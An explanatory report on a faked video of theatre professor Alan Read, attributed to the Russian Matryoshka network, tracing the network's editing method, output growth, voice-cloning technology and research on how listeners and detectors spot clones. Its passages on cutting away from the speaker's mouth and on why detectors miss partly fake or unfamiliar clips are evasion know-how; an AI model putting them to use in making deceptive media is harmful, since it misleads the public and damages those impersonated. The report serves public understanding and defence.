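# The fake video of Professor Alan Read and the Russian network linked to it

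## What happened to Alan Read and what the BBC reported

Alan Read is Professor of Theatre at King's College London. In February 2026 the BBC reported that someone had taken a genuine video of him that King's had posted and used a synthetic copy of his voice to make him appear to attack the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the European Union. Read had not said any of it. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, judged that a Russia-aligned network called Matryoshka was probably behind the fake.

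The same BBC article described a separate Russian network, Storm-1516. Researchers at Clemson University link Storm-1516 to veterans of the "troll factory", the covert social media operation that Wagner mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin ran from St Petersburg. Many summaries merge the two networks and say that Prigozhin's former staff faked Read's voice. That claim does not follow from NewsGuard's conclusions about the video or Clemson's conclusions about Storm-1516.

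A deepfake is audio, an image or video that someone has made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. In Read's case, the reported fake element is the voice, which makes it a voice clone, or synthetic speech that software builds from a recording of a person to imitate them. According to the University at Buffalo (2026), a few seconds of audio are now enough to make a convincing clone, including pauses and breathing noises. A promotional video in which the person speaks provides enough audio for this.

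An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort to shape what a foreign public believes or discusses. Attribution is a judgement about who is behind one, and careful investigators say how confident they are in it. On 4 February 2026, a counterfeit of the French news site France-Soir carried an article accusing Macron of links to Jeffrey Epstein, under the name of a *Le Parisien* journalist who had not written it. *La désinformation assistée par IA ?* (Deschamps, 2026) reports that VIGINUM, the French government agency that detects foreign digital interference, attributed that operation to Storm-1516 with "very high confidence". NewsGuard made a much weaker judgement about the Read video, that Matryoshka was probably responsible.

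### The reel and the altered copy

King's posted a reel, a short social media clip, featuring Read. Both the clip and the university's name on it were authentic. Somebody copied the clip and replaced his speech with the cloned voice. An obscure account then tagged Read in an altered copy. Platforms normally alert people when they are tagged, so whoever ran the account either wanted Read to see the fake or did not mind if he did.

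Read found a fake video of himself delivering a political tirade. In it, a cloned voice described Macron and other leaders as "aboard the Titanic". Read was surprised to come across the video, according to Prayer Alert's *Social media*, a one-paragraph summary of the BBC story in a Christian newsletter.

Prayer Alert describes both Read's face and his voice as synthetic, while the BBC reported that the pictures came from the genuine King's reel and the voice was fake. The BBC is the better authority here because Prayer Alert was summarising its report, though someone may also have retouched the mouth to fit the new words. The difference matters to viewers because checking real footage for signs of a generated face won't reveal a fake voice.

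Read's work touches on politics, but not on Macron, the EU or the war in Ukraine. King's College London's page *Professor Alan Read* lists cultural activism among his fields, and one of his courses uses theatre to think about "politics, ethics and activism". He has written about the public inquiry into the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London as a meeting point of legal process and performance, and has offered broadcasters pieces on pandemic politics. The page's closest link to European affairs is the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, which gave him a research award and whose workshop on theatre and communities he curated in the 1980s. He is not a commentator on French foreign policy, and a viewer who looked him up would find a real professor with a long publication list and no reason to be giving this speech.

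He was not the first academic this had happened to. In December 2024 The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reported that Matryoshka had been manipulating recordings of scholars, including the historian Ronald Hutton of the University of Bristol, who confirmed that the political statements in his video were not his own. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 909* is a dated record of that campaign and lists researchers' other names for Matryoshka, Operation Overload and Storm-1679.

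### Why Macron

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Ukraine has relied heavily on weapons and money from Western governments to defend itself. Russian operations target European publics because these governments answer to voters, and making voters doubt their leaders or despise Ukraine may reduce this aid. France has attracted particular attention because of what Macron did when American support began to weaken.

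NewsGuard gave this explanation in *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals* (2025). Its analysts had identified five false claims about France that had gone viral since late 2024, in a campaign that drew 55 million views. They interpreted the campaign as retaliation against Macron, who had been increasing military support for Ukraine while President Trump was backing away from it. This inference rests on timing. NewsGuard also pointed to the turmoil in French politics, where a court had barred the far-right leader Marine Le Pen from the 2027 presidential election after an embezzlement conviction, which was then under appeal. That turmoil could have made France an attractive target whatever Macron's position on Ukraine, and the two explanations are compatible.

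The attacks on Macron in the months around the Read video varied widely in ambition. Euronews (2025) reported that on 1 December 2025 pro-Russian accounts were sharing an IQ test, with a below-average score, that Macron had supposedly taken while working at the investment bank Rothschild & Co. The Epstein article appeared two months later. The Read video was milder. In it, a theatre professor appears to compare European leaders to passengers on a doomed liner. The video offers only an opinion, falsely attributed to Read, with no invented crime or forged document that a reporter could check.

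Storm-1516 has also targeted French public figures other than Macron. By August 2026 it had used deepfakes and manipulated voices against Raphaël Glucksmann, who hopes to succeed Macron, along with Glucksmann's partner, Léa Salamé, and the journalist Edwy Plenel, according to *AI-Driven Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets French Presidential Candidate* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor.

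### The BBC's argument about a wider wave

Daria Mosolova of BBC Monitoring, the part of the BBC that follows media around the world, reported the Read case on 27 February 2026. Nearly everything public about the case, including NewsGuard's judgement, traces back to her article. She used Read's experience to introduce the larger subject named in her headline, *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns* (2026). The headline is given here as the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, lists it among its researchers' media appearances.

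She argued that the Read video was part of a wave of similar videos, most of which researchers suspected came from Russia. Some attacked European leaders and others tried to discredit Ukraine, and newer AI tools had made realistic videos cheaper and easier to produce. Sophie Williams-Dunning, a cyber and technology researcher at RUSI, noted that Western governments could sanction the Russian media companies RT and Sputnik soon after the invasion began because everybody knew who owned them. She said campaigns of anonymous videos give Moscow "plausible deniability", which complicates any response. A government can ban a known broadcaster, but it is much less clear what it should ban when an unknown account posts a clip with a British university's name on it.

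The volume of incidents supports the idea of a wave fairly well. The EU's diplomatic service counted 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025, and 27% of those it analysed involved AI-generated text, synthetic audio or manipulated video, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. That is a substantial share, but the analysts noticed no AI in nearly three quarters of the incidents. The service attributed 29% of incidents to Russia and 6% to China, and named neither country for the remaining two thirds or so, which suggests how easily those responsible can deny involvement.

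The wave also includes videos about the war itself. GADMO, a German-Austrian network of fact-checkers and researchers, has examined AI clips of weeping Ukrainian soldiers and supposed desertions, and traces many of them to pro-Russian actors. It believes the clips are meant to make the army look demoralised and so weaken international support. The makers follow the news closely and produced such clips during the fighting for the city of Pokrovsk. They also often return to Ukraine's mobilisation of new soldiers, a sensitive subject in a country that lowered its conscription age from 27 to 25 in 2024.

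Later figures are consistent with this. In *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*, which covers the period to September 2026, NewsGuard reported that Russian fakes using the names of real news organisations had increased by 850% in a year. A rise that steep can start from a small base, and a fake news report differs from a video of a professor with a cloned voice, although both exploit someone else's reputation. In December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned at the Doha Forum that AI could amplify Russian disinformation, as reported in Meanwhile in Ukraine's *MI6 Warns AI Could Amplify Russia’s Information War Against the West* (2026). Her warning shows how seriously governments take the problem, but it does not measure the problem's scale.

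"Supercharging" also suggests that the videos work, but the EU's tally doesn't measure that, because it includes incidents whether or not they persuaded anyone.

### Two networks that are easy to confuse

A quick reader of Mosolova's article could mistake the two Russian networks it describes for one. Both attack Macron and use AI, and they have similar names. One is called Storm-1516, and the other, Matryoshka, is also known as Storm-1679.

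The name Matryoshka also causes confusion, because writers use the Russian word for a nesting doll to describe any layered deception. A UNITED24 Media article on Storm-1516, for example, uses "Matryoshka" as the name of a strategy that Storm-1516 uses. A reader who started there would reasonably conclude that a Matryoshka video is a Storm-1516 video, and would then link the troll factory to the fake video of Alan Read.

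VIGINUM treats Matryoshka and Storm-1516 as separate operations and has published a report on each. Matryoshka has been active since at least September 2023, according to VIGINUM's report on the French public information site Vie publique. Its operators publish fakes that usually impersonate North American or European media and public figures, then press journalists and fact-checkers in more than sixty countries to investigate them. VIGINUM has been documenting Storm-1516 since the end of 2023. That network specialises in invented scandals, and the Epstein article is a typical example. Some accounts qualify even Storm-1516's connection to the troll factory. The AI Incident Database, for example, refers to "potential veterans" of the Internet Research Agency, the troll factory's formal name.

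### What is not public

For a case that made international news, the Read video has left a thin record. Five basic facts are unknown.

- The date of posting. The altered copy must have appeared after the King's reel and before the BBC article of 27 February 2026. Nothing narrower is public.
- The first account. An obscure account tagged Read, but it may only have passed on a copy that another account had already posted.
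- The number of views. Deschamps puts the Epstein article at about 1.1 million, which is no guide to this case. A different network ran that operation, and VIGINUM thought that the accounts pushing it on X were very probably paid.
- The software. If a few seconds of audio are enough for a good clone, the quality of the voice does little to narrow down which tool produced it.
- Whether any platform removed the video. It is equally unclear whether Read or King's asked for its removal.

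## How the video was put together and why academics are chosen

No one has published a shot-by-shot account of the Read video, but researchers have examined enough of Matryoshka's other videos of academics to show how it was probably made. The makers start with a real clip in which a speaker gives their name and institution. They then cut to stock pictures, such as a portrait of a politician or scenes from the war in Ukraine, while a clone of the speaker's voice delivers the political message.

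The opening is convincing because it is a genuine recording of Read, so the face, voice and university are all his. By the time the clone replaces the recording, viewers already know who is speaking and have little reason to question his identity.

The cut then spares the makers from faking the mouth, the hardest part of faking a person who is talking. English speakers close their lips for p, b and m, and touch the lower lip to the upper teeth for f and v, so viewers can often tell when the words don't match the face. If the speaker stays on screen, a forger has to generate new lip movements, time them to the new audio and blend them into a moving face. With a photograph of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, on screen, the forger needs only a soundtrack, and can make it any length or rewrite the speech without redoing the pictures.

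News reports and promotional videos routinely show other footage while a speaker goes on talking, so viewers are used to this kind of edit and the cut is not a warning sign in itself. However, the opening of the fake comes from a public video, and anyone who finds that video can compare the two and see where they differ.

### Which steps are documented for Read

Mosolova's BBC article documents the start and end of this pattern. It includes a frame of the genuine clip, in which Read stands outside next to a brick building and red railings, with the subtitle "hello, I'm Alan Read". King's posted the reel, which identified his institution whether or not he named it aloud. The article also describes the tirade delivered in a cloned voice, which it calls nearly identical to Read's.

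The cut to other pictures is an inference. Mosolova calls the new soundtrack a voice-over, which often means speech over pictures of something else but can mean any added audio. She says the video featured Read's face but doesn't say for how long. Read told her that "almost everything" in the video was egregious, which would fit a genuine greeting followed by a fake speech, though the word "almost" is weak evidence. The makers could have left him on screen throughout and either altered his mouth or hoped nobody would look closely.

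A cut is still the most likely explanation, because Matryoshka's videos of academics usually contain one. But NewsGuard linked the Read video to the network because it shared features with the network's other work, so the link isn't independent proof that the video had all those features.

### The Hutton video

The best documented precedent is the December 2024 video of the Bristol historian Ronald Hutton. Bot Blocker, a Russian activist group that posts on X as @antibot4navalny, uncovered it in a batch of fakes that also used recordings of academics from Cambridge, Harvard, Princeton, the University of Cumbria and Sciences Po in Paris. The Insider's *Fake AI versions of world-renowned academics are spreading claims* describes the edit in detail.

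Hutton's original talk was about folklore and vampires and did not mention Zelensky or Ukraine. The fake begins with real footage of him discussing the study of folklore. The picture then changes to a portrait of Zelensky, and a clone of Hutton's voice says the president is a vampire who feeds on the lives of the citizens he sends to war. Whoever wrote the script had evidently paid attention to the talk's subject and based the insult on it, so that a listener could take it for the professor's next point.

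The Insider and Bot Blocker found the source recording, which shows that the political passage was added. A good mimic could have produced the added speech without software, but the University of Bristol analysed the video at The Insider's request and confirmed the use of AI. The Insider doesn't describe the university's method, so the technical strength of this finding is hard to judge. However, the university issued a statement disowning the political remarks, and Hutton disowned them himself. Together with the original recording, this leaves little doubt that the remarks were fake.

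Most of the scripts fit their speakers less well. In February 2025 the network posted a video of Isabelle Bourdon, a senior lecturer at the University of Montpellier, in which she seemed to encourage Germans to riot and to vote for the far-right party Alternative for Germany. According to Gilbert's WIRED article *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, the footage came from the university's YouTube channel, where Bourdon had been discussing a social science prize she had won. A French academic has no obvious reason to tell Germans how to vote, and the prize doesn't connect her to the subject, so the makers apparently thought her title was enough to make her convincing.

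### An ambulance worker and an actress

The method works on anyone who has introduced themselves on camera. In 2025 the network cloned the voice of Aaron, an emergency medical adviser from Preston who answers calls to 999, Britain's emergency number. The Independent's *999 call handler's voice cloned by AI* identifies the source of the voice as a video posted by his employer, the North West Ambulance Service, in which he explained which services would be open over Easter. The network meant the fake to spread fear before Poland's presidential election in May. Olga Robinson traced Aaron for the BBC's *British 999 call handler's voice cloned by Russian network using AI*, which reports that the campaign also took the identities of other British public sector workers.

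Aaron was shocked by the video and thought his friends and family would probably have believed it. He can judge the clone better than most people because he knows how he talks, although people's own voices often sound odd to them on recordings. His case confirms the use of a real source clip and a cloned voice. As with Read, the published accounts don't mention a cut to other pictures.

A set of celebrity videos from February 2026, the month in which the BBC reported on Read, clearly shows the cut from genuine footage to other images. *Deepfake celebrity videos used to pressure Europe over Ukraine*, by Paternoster and Schumann, examines one that opens with a genuine clip of the actress Gabriella Pizzolo from Cameo, a website where celebrities sell personalised messages to fans, usually short clips in which they speak straight to the camera. Images of the war then replace her, and a manipulated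 voice-over accuses European leaders of committing tax fraud to support Kyiv. Other videos in the set featured the actors Nikki Blonsky and Jon Seda, and the campaign called on European leaders to press Zelensky into a peace deal on Russia's terms.

Cameo suits this purpose unusually well because customers can ask for particular words, whereas a university chooses what its professors say in a promotional reel. A forger could in principle order the opening they need, but it is unclear whether the makers did so or copied an existing clip. Bot Blocker's researchers say the campaign's tactics resemble Matryoshka's earlier work, and they treat it as the network's own. Paternoster and Schumann report that, to the researchers' knowledge, this was the first time Matryoshka had used a hashtag to spread its videos or tried to create a real-life event, a "flash mob" against Zelensky on Hollywood Boulevard.

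### Why academics

*Stolen voices* (2025), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), has the best figures on whose voices the network clones. ISD, a research organisation that regularly samples Matryoshka's posts, reviewed 135 items the network posted on X between January and March 2025. About 40% of the videos combined what appeared to be real footage of academics, reporters or police officers with AI-generated audio. The network cloned academics roughly four times as often as people from other sectors. If that ratio compares academics with all other sectors combined, about four in five of the cloned speakers were academics.

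The sample was small. Forty per cent of 135 items is 54, and some of the items were still images, so it contained fewer than 54 videos of this kind. ISD also found its material by searching for countries and themes that Russian operations often target, and X had deleted some posts before the analysts could record them. The preference for academics is large enough that it would remain even if the figures were off by a good deal, but the exact ratio may be wrong.

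ISD says academics are chosen because the public regards them as authoritative and generally doesn't recognise them. Most people in France know what Macron sounds like and roughly what he would say. Very few know this about a professor of theatre in London, so they may not notice an imperfect clone or an opinion the real person would never express. The academics' expertise doesn't have to be relevant. Hutton studies the past, Bourdon was talking about a prize and Read teaches theatre, yet each appeared to be an expert giving a verdict on European politics.

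Academics may be chosen partly because suitable footage of them is plentiful, though this is an outsider's inference, since nobody from the operation has explained its choices. Universities publish many short videos in which a member of staff faces the camera, gives their name and speaks clearly with no one else talking, which is exactly the material the edit requires. Nobody has counted how many such clips exist of professors compared with police officers or nurses, so it is hard to tell whether the operation prefers academics or uses them because the footage is available. The two explanations support each other, and I expect both are true, but ISD's figures cannot show how much each contributes.

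People with no connection to Russian propaganda have also chosen experts as subjects for fake videos. *Revealed*, an investigation by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found deepfakes of health experts promoting supplements on TikTok and Instagram. Eight of the videos showed Duncan Selbie, a former chief executive of Public Health England, supposedly talking about menopause, and seem to have been made from a talk he gave at a conference. Selbie doesn't use social media and hadn't seen the videos until Full Fact contacted him. Such people are useful both for selling supplements and for attacking a president because they have respected titles, appear in public recordings and may never notice the fakes.

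Matryoshka has also looked for people of this middling prominence when it needed names for its accounts. *Operation Overload*, a Clemson University study by Fecher, Warren and colleagues (2026), tracked the network on Bluesky, a social media platform similar to X, in January and February 2025. The network was stealing the identities of "moderately known" people, from political candidates to university staff. Many of them had not yet opened Bluesky accounts, so the availability of their names clearly mattered in this case, alongside their reputations.

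Read fits the profile that ISD published in May 2025, nearly ten months before the BBC reported his case. In early 2025 the network most often impersonated French, British or German organisations, and it mentioned Macron more than any other politician. The Cameo actors fit the profile less well, since celebrities are useful because people recognise them, but the same editing evidently works for both.

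### A drop in 2025 and a return in 2026

In the second quarter of 2025, the network shifted away from impersonating individuals and towards media organisations, according to ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025). Posts that impersonated individuals fell by 30 percentage points to 7% of the total, while those that impersonated media organisations rose from 50% to 70%. The main media targets were Euronews, the BBC and the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. The share of posts in English rose from 69% to 96%.

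ISD thought the network was probably trying to produce material faster and more simply. This is plausible because, although cloning software may need only seconds of audio, somebody still has to find a suitable speaker, cut the clip at the right point and write a script that follows from it. Putting a broadcaster's logo on a video takes less thought, and the logo can be reused. The fake of Aaron, the ambulance worker, dates from this quarter, so the network had cut back on cloning individuals but had not stopped.

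By early 2026 cloned voices were prominent again, in the videos of Read and the Cameo actors. They were still in use that September, when Lautman (2026), in *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms*, described 16 recent videos aimed at American voters. The makers had taken real footage of celebrities including Julia Roberts and Christopher Lloyd, manipulated the audio so that they appeared to tell people not to vote for Democrats, and added the CNN logo. These videos impersonate both a person and a news outlet. A year earlier, ISD had seen one of these methods become more common and the other less common.

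The evidence that cloned individuals have returned consists of individual cases. ISD's 7% came from a broad sample, and there is no comparable percentage for 2026. Cloned individuals may be as common as they were in early 2025, or they may just be getting more press, since a fake video of Julia Roberts attracts more reporters than a fake Euronews clip.

### How fast the output grew

CheckFirst, a Finnish software company, and Reset Tech, a London-based nonprofit that tracks disinformation, have counted the network's output in a series of reports. In June 2025 they reported 230 unique items, including videos, images, QR codes and fake websites, from July 2023 to June 2024, and 587 from September 2024 to May 2025. Their first report, *Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues, 2024), gave a different figure for the early period, which makes the growth harder to measure.

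| Report | Period | Items | Calendar months | Items per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | August 2023 to April 2024 | over 250 | 9 | about 28 |
| June 2025 | July 2023 to June 2024 | 230 | 12 | about 19 |
| June 2025 | September 2024 to May 2025 | 587 | 9 | about 65 |

The 2025 report's figures show the monthly rate rising by a factor of about 3.4. The researchers describe the later period as eight months, which would make the later rate 73 items a month and the increase a factor of 3.8. But the first report found more items in a shorter stretch of the same year, most likely because the later count was stricter about what made an item unique. If the higher early figure is more accurate, output rose by a factor of about 2.3. The network was certainly producing more, roughly two to four times as much.

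The researchers say the operation used free AI tools. Atanasova told Gilbert that it did not appear to have any custom software and relied on publicly available voice and image generators. The team could confidently identify only one, an image generator called Flux AI. They also said that AI had helped make most of the 587 items.

"Most" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all. If AI was used in about 70% of the later items, the rest would come to roughly 19 a month, the same as the earlier total, and AI could account for the whole increase. If it was used in only just over half, the number of items made without AI would still have risen by about 70%, so something else must have contributed. Even the higher share would not prove that AI caused the increase, because the network might have been able to make the same items without it.

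Voice cloning cannot explain all of the growth. The number of videos rose from 150 to 367 over nearly the same periods, but their share of all items barely changed, from 65% to 63%. Images, QR codes and other items grew just as quickly, so whatever drove the expansion affected the whole operation.

Several changes that had little to do with AI happened at the same time. CheckFirst's September 2024 *Operation Overload* update reported that the network had added new formats that summer, including fake TikTok videos and fake magazine covers. The network also began posting on Bluesky and then TikTok, which expanded both its reach and the range of places where researchers could find its material. It produced material for Germany's federal election in February 2025 and Poland's presidential election that May. It also often tells one false story in several formats at once, which the researchers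 call "content amalgamation", so the number of items can rise much faster than the number of stories.

Researchers had also become better at finding the material. Antibot4Navalny exposed the network only in January 2024, so anyone counting its 2023 posts had to recover them later, when some had probably disappeared. By September 2024 the teams knew what to look for. The operation may also have hired more people or received more money. Researchers gathered more than 700 of its emails to journalists and fact-checkers for the 2025 report, up from 221 for the first, even though AI had not written the text. This is a small sign of a general expansion, but more recipients may simply have been handing the emails over.

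In *Cheap Tricks*, a study for the analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) compared several influence operations and found that AI had made them faster and larger, but the material was still poor. They describe this network's voice-overs as typically low-quality. The clones of Read and Aaron were evidently much better, so quality varies a great deal between videos.

The most recent count comes from ISD's *An old dog with no new tricks* (2026), which identified 269 posts over 21 days before Germany's state and municipal elections in September 2026, or about 13 a day. Several posts may carry the same item, so this figure isn't comparable with CheckFirst's. ISD found that the network recycled stories and formats, made basic production errors and did little to adapt its material to local politics.

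## How voice cloning works and how well it can be detected

A voice-cloning system takes a short recording of a person and a written text, and produces speech that sounds like that person reading the text. An encoder first turns the recording into numbers that describe the voice. A model then predicts how that voice would sound speaking the new text, and finally a vocoder or decoder turns the prediction into a sound wave.

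*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) traces this design through several decades of research. Older systems needed many recordings of every new speaker. From about 2018, researchers built models that take the description of the voice as an input, so one model can imitate almost anyone without further training.

### From a recording to a new sentence

The simplest description of a voice is a speaker embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that an encoder produces from a recording. Engineers train the encoder to tell speakers apart, so two recordings of one person should give similar lists even when the words differ.

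Many newer systems keep more of the recording. *Voxtral TTS* (2026), from the French company Mistral, describes a system whose encoder divides the audio into 12.5 frames a second and represents each frame by 37 whole numbers, or tokens. One token mainly captures what the speaker is saying, and the other 36 capture how the speech sounds. The encoder therefore produces about 460 numbers a second, compared with 24,000 in the raw audio.

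The system puts the tokens of the reference recording in a sequence, followed by the new text. A language model, the kind of software that writes a chatbot's replies, then continues the sequence frame by frame. For each frame, it predicts the token for the content, and a smaller model produces the other 36 tokens by starting from random noise and adjusting it in eight steps. The decoder turns the tokens into sound.

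Mistral trained its model on examples that each contained a sample of a voice, a text and a recording of the text in that voice. The model had to predict the recording from the other two. This taught it to generate new speech in a voice from a sample, even if that voice wasn't in its training data.

In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of description in Qwen3-TTS, a Chinese system that offers both. Continuing from the recording copied the timbre of a clean voice more closely, while using the embedding matched timing more closely. Both versions kept a steadier pace than real speakers do. Sun and colleagues describe a related weakness in models that minimise their average error. These models drift towards an average speaker, so a clone can sound human but lack some of the habits of the person it imitates.

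A forger can also start from speech instead of text. In voice conversion, someone performs the script, supplying the pauses and emphasis, and software changes the performer's voice into the target's. No public information shows which method produced the voice in the Read video.

### How much audio a clone needs

Three seconds of recorded speech is now a common minimum for cloning a voice. Voxtral accepts recordings of 3 to 30 seconds, and *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) also reports that three seconds is enough for its system, which its developers trained on more than five million hours of speech. Both teams released their models for download, so users can run them without going through a company's website.

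Longer reference audio makes a clone sound more like the speaker, up to a point. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), listeners' ratings of similarity rose from 3.87 with two seconds of audio to 4.02 with six, then barely changed with longer audio. The margins of error were about a tenth of a point, so even the two-second clones did fairly well. In *Alania-2* (2026), which tested a Turkish system, similarity improved more slowly. The computed score was 0.56 at five seconds and between 0.64 and 0.67 at 20 to 30 seconds, but with longer clips the speech broke down.

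Recording quality also matters. When the Alania-2 team added background noise only 12 decibels quieter than the speech, the system skipped 29% to 49% of the words. University promotional videos usually don't have this problem.

The picture may soon be easier to fake too. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes a video generator that creates pictures and sound together and can give the speaker a voice copied from a short recording. It beat five dedicated voice-cloning systems on automatic measures of similarity. The paper is about copying voices, not faces, but generators like this may make it less necessary to cut away from the speaker's mouth, as Matryoshka's editors usually do.

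### What listeners can hear

A voice clone can fail to sound like the person or fail to sound human. Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested these separately in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025). They used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone the voices of 220 American speakers from recordings of each speaker's answers to two prompts.

In their identity test, 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking. The researchers did not tell them that some voices might be artificial. When both clips were genuine and came from one speaker, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was a clone, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the median was 11%, so the listeners weren't just answering "same" to every pair.

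Someone watching the Read video is in a similar position if it follows Matryoshka's usual pattern of a genuine opening followed by a cloned voice.

Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. They did somewhat better on longer clips and on unscripted speech. The study's clips averaged about five seconds. A political tirade in a video may well run longer, but it is scripted.

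Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners were even less able to tell clones from real voices. Fifty British listeners judged 40 real voices and clones of the same 40 speakers, and labelled 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones as human. Psychologists measure such a gap with d′ ("d-prime"), which converts both percentages to positions on a bell curve and subtracts one from the other. A d′ of zero means listeners can't tell the two apart. Here it averaged 0.10, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A repeat with 50 more listeners gave 0.13, barely above zero.

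The conditions favoured the clones. Lavan and colleagues made each one from around four minutes of speech, then removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both the real and artificial clips. This made for a fair comparison of the voices themselves, but it deprived listeners of clues they might have in ordinary life.

Hearing convincing voice clones also makes people more likely to doubt real speech. In another experiment, Lavan and colleagues mixed the same 40 real recordings with synthetic voices that did not copy anyone. Listeners labelled 81% of the real recordings as human, compared with 62% when they heard them among the clones.

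Müller and Choong (2026) found a similar pattern over time in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*. They collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online listening game, covering 138 speech systems, and compared the results with those from a 2021 version. Accuracy on fakes hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%.

They conclude that people are losing trust in genuine recordings. That is plausible, but two of the three collections that supplied the 2026 game's real clips came out after 2021, so the clips may just have been harder to judge. The average for fakes also includes many older systems, and accuracy for commercial systems was only 61.3%. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells voice cloning.

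Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, played Lavan's clips once each to 172 people aged 18 to 30. The listeners were right 54% of the time, and their confidence in an answer did not predict whether it was correct.

Put on one scale, the experiments look like this:

| Experiment | Listeners | Fakes judged human | Real voices judged human |
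|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 50 | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with generic AI voices added | 50 | 70% | 72% |
| Ivory and colleagues | 172 | 49% | 56% |
| Müller and Choong, all systems | 1,768 | 29% | 64% |
| Müller and Choong, commercial systems | part of the same group | 39% | 64% |

The gap between the last two columns shows how well listeners could tell clones from real voices, and it ranges from 2 to 35 percentage points. All the small gaps come from Lavan's clips, which Ivory reused. Those clips date from 2024, so Ivory's result applies to older clones, and today's may be more convincing.

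Cloned speech is easier to identify when listeners can compare it directly with a real recording. Baroudi and colleagues played a real clip and its synthetic counterpart side by side, and listeners mistook Qwen3-TTS for the real one in 27% to 36% of rounds, depending on the version. For three other systems the figure was 9% or less. Only three people took part, far too few to give firm percentages. They explained that the clones copied the voice but left out the sounds around it, such as other people talking and microphone noise. Someone watching a video like Read's could listen for the outdoor background vanishing when the speech changes, although an editor can add background noise or music to hide the join.

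Practice may help a little. Müller and Choong's players, who learned the right answer after every clip, scored 67% in their first five rounds, while those who had played more than 15 rounds scored 71%. Some of that rise may have come from weaker players giving up. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fakes but did not improve their judgements.

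In all these experiments except Barrington's identity test, participants were asked to look for fakes. Someone scrolling through a feed isn't looking for them, so real-world detection is probably worse.

### How automatic detectors work

Most detectors are AI models trained on large sets of real and synthetic speech. Some look for faint traces that vocoders leave in the signal. Others examine pronunciation, such as how a vowel changes next to a particular consonant, on the theory that software may get these details wrong because it generates speech without a vocal tract.

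The detector gives each clip a score and labels it fake if the score is above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine clips. Researchers often summarise this trade-off with the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine clips wrongly flagged. A rate of 0% means the detector makes no errors, and 50% means it does no better than chance.

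Under good conditions, detectors are much more accurate than people. In Müller and Choong's game, their detector was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the players. Its accuracy fell to 83.7% on systems that, like Voxtral, generate audio tokens with a language model.

Accuracy can fall much further on social media. According to *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper by a company that makes detectors, eleven academic detectors had equal error rates between 40% and 50% on a collection of social media fakes in 14 languages, which is close to guessing. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), which used fakes that had circulated publicly, the best commercial audio detector was 89% accurate and caught 84% of the fakes. The researchers think limitations in their audio labelling probably made the commercial tools look more accurate than they are.

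### Why detectors fail on real clips

Compression alone no longer seems to be much of an obstacle to detection, although it is the usual explanation for detectors' errors. Platforms shrink audio files by discarding detail that listeners barely notice, and that detail can include the traces of a vocoder. *BreathNet* (2026) reports tests of three recent detectors on MP3, M4A and OGG files. Their overall error rates stayed around 1.5% to 2% in conditions ranging from no compression to very low-quality M4A.

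A clip on social media, though, may have been compressed several times, overlaid with music or recorded from another screen. These changes can also make genuine speech look fake. Baroudi and colleagues ran a widely used detector called AASIST on air traffic control radio, and it flagged 99% of the real recordings as fake. Its developers had trained it on clean studio speech, which sounds very different from a pilot on a noisy radio.

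Detectors have at least as much trouble with unfamiliar generators. The version of AASIST that Baroudi and colleagues used was trained on fakes collected in 2019. Outside the radio recordings, it caught 86% to 91% of clones from XTTS-v2, an older system, but only 1% to 39% of those from Qwen3-TTS. It also wrongly flagged 14% to 19% of the genuine clips. A newer detector would do better, but developers can only train on generators that already exist. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out that the standard test collections lack the latest generators, so a good test score may be a poor guide to how well a detector catches this year's fakes.

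A detector's score also depends heavily on the test. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) cites a detector with an error rate of 0.03% on one collection and 31.94% on another. Retraining can recover some of the lost accuracy. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, an open-source detector reached 86% accuracy after developers retrained it on some of that collection's clips, which suggests that unfamiliar material causes much of the problem.

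Partly fake clips are even harder to detect, and they matter most here because Matryoshka's videos of academics usually begin with the person's real voice. *SPADE* (2026) notes that most research has treated a recording as either wholly real or wholly synthetic. If a detector gives one score to a whole clip, the genuine part can pull that score towards "real". Some tools examine only part of a clip. The version of AASIST that Baroudi and colleagues tested cuts its input to about four seconds. If those seconds came from the start of the Hutton video, they would contain only Ronald Hutton's real voice.

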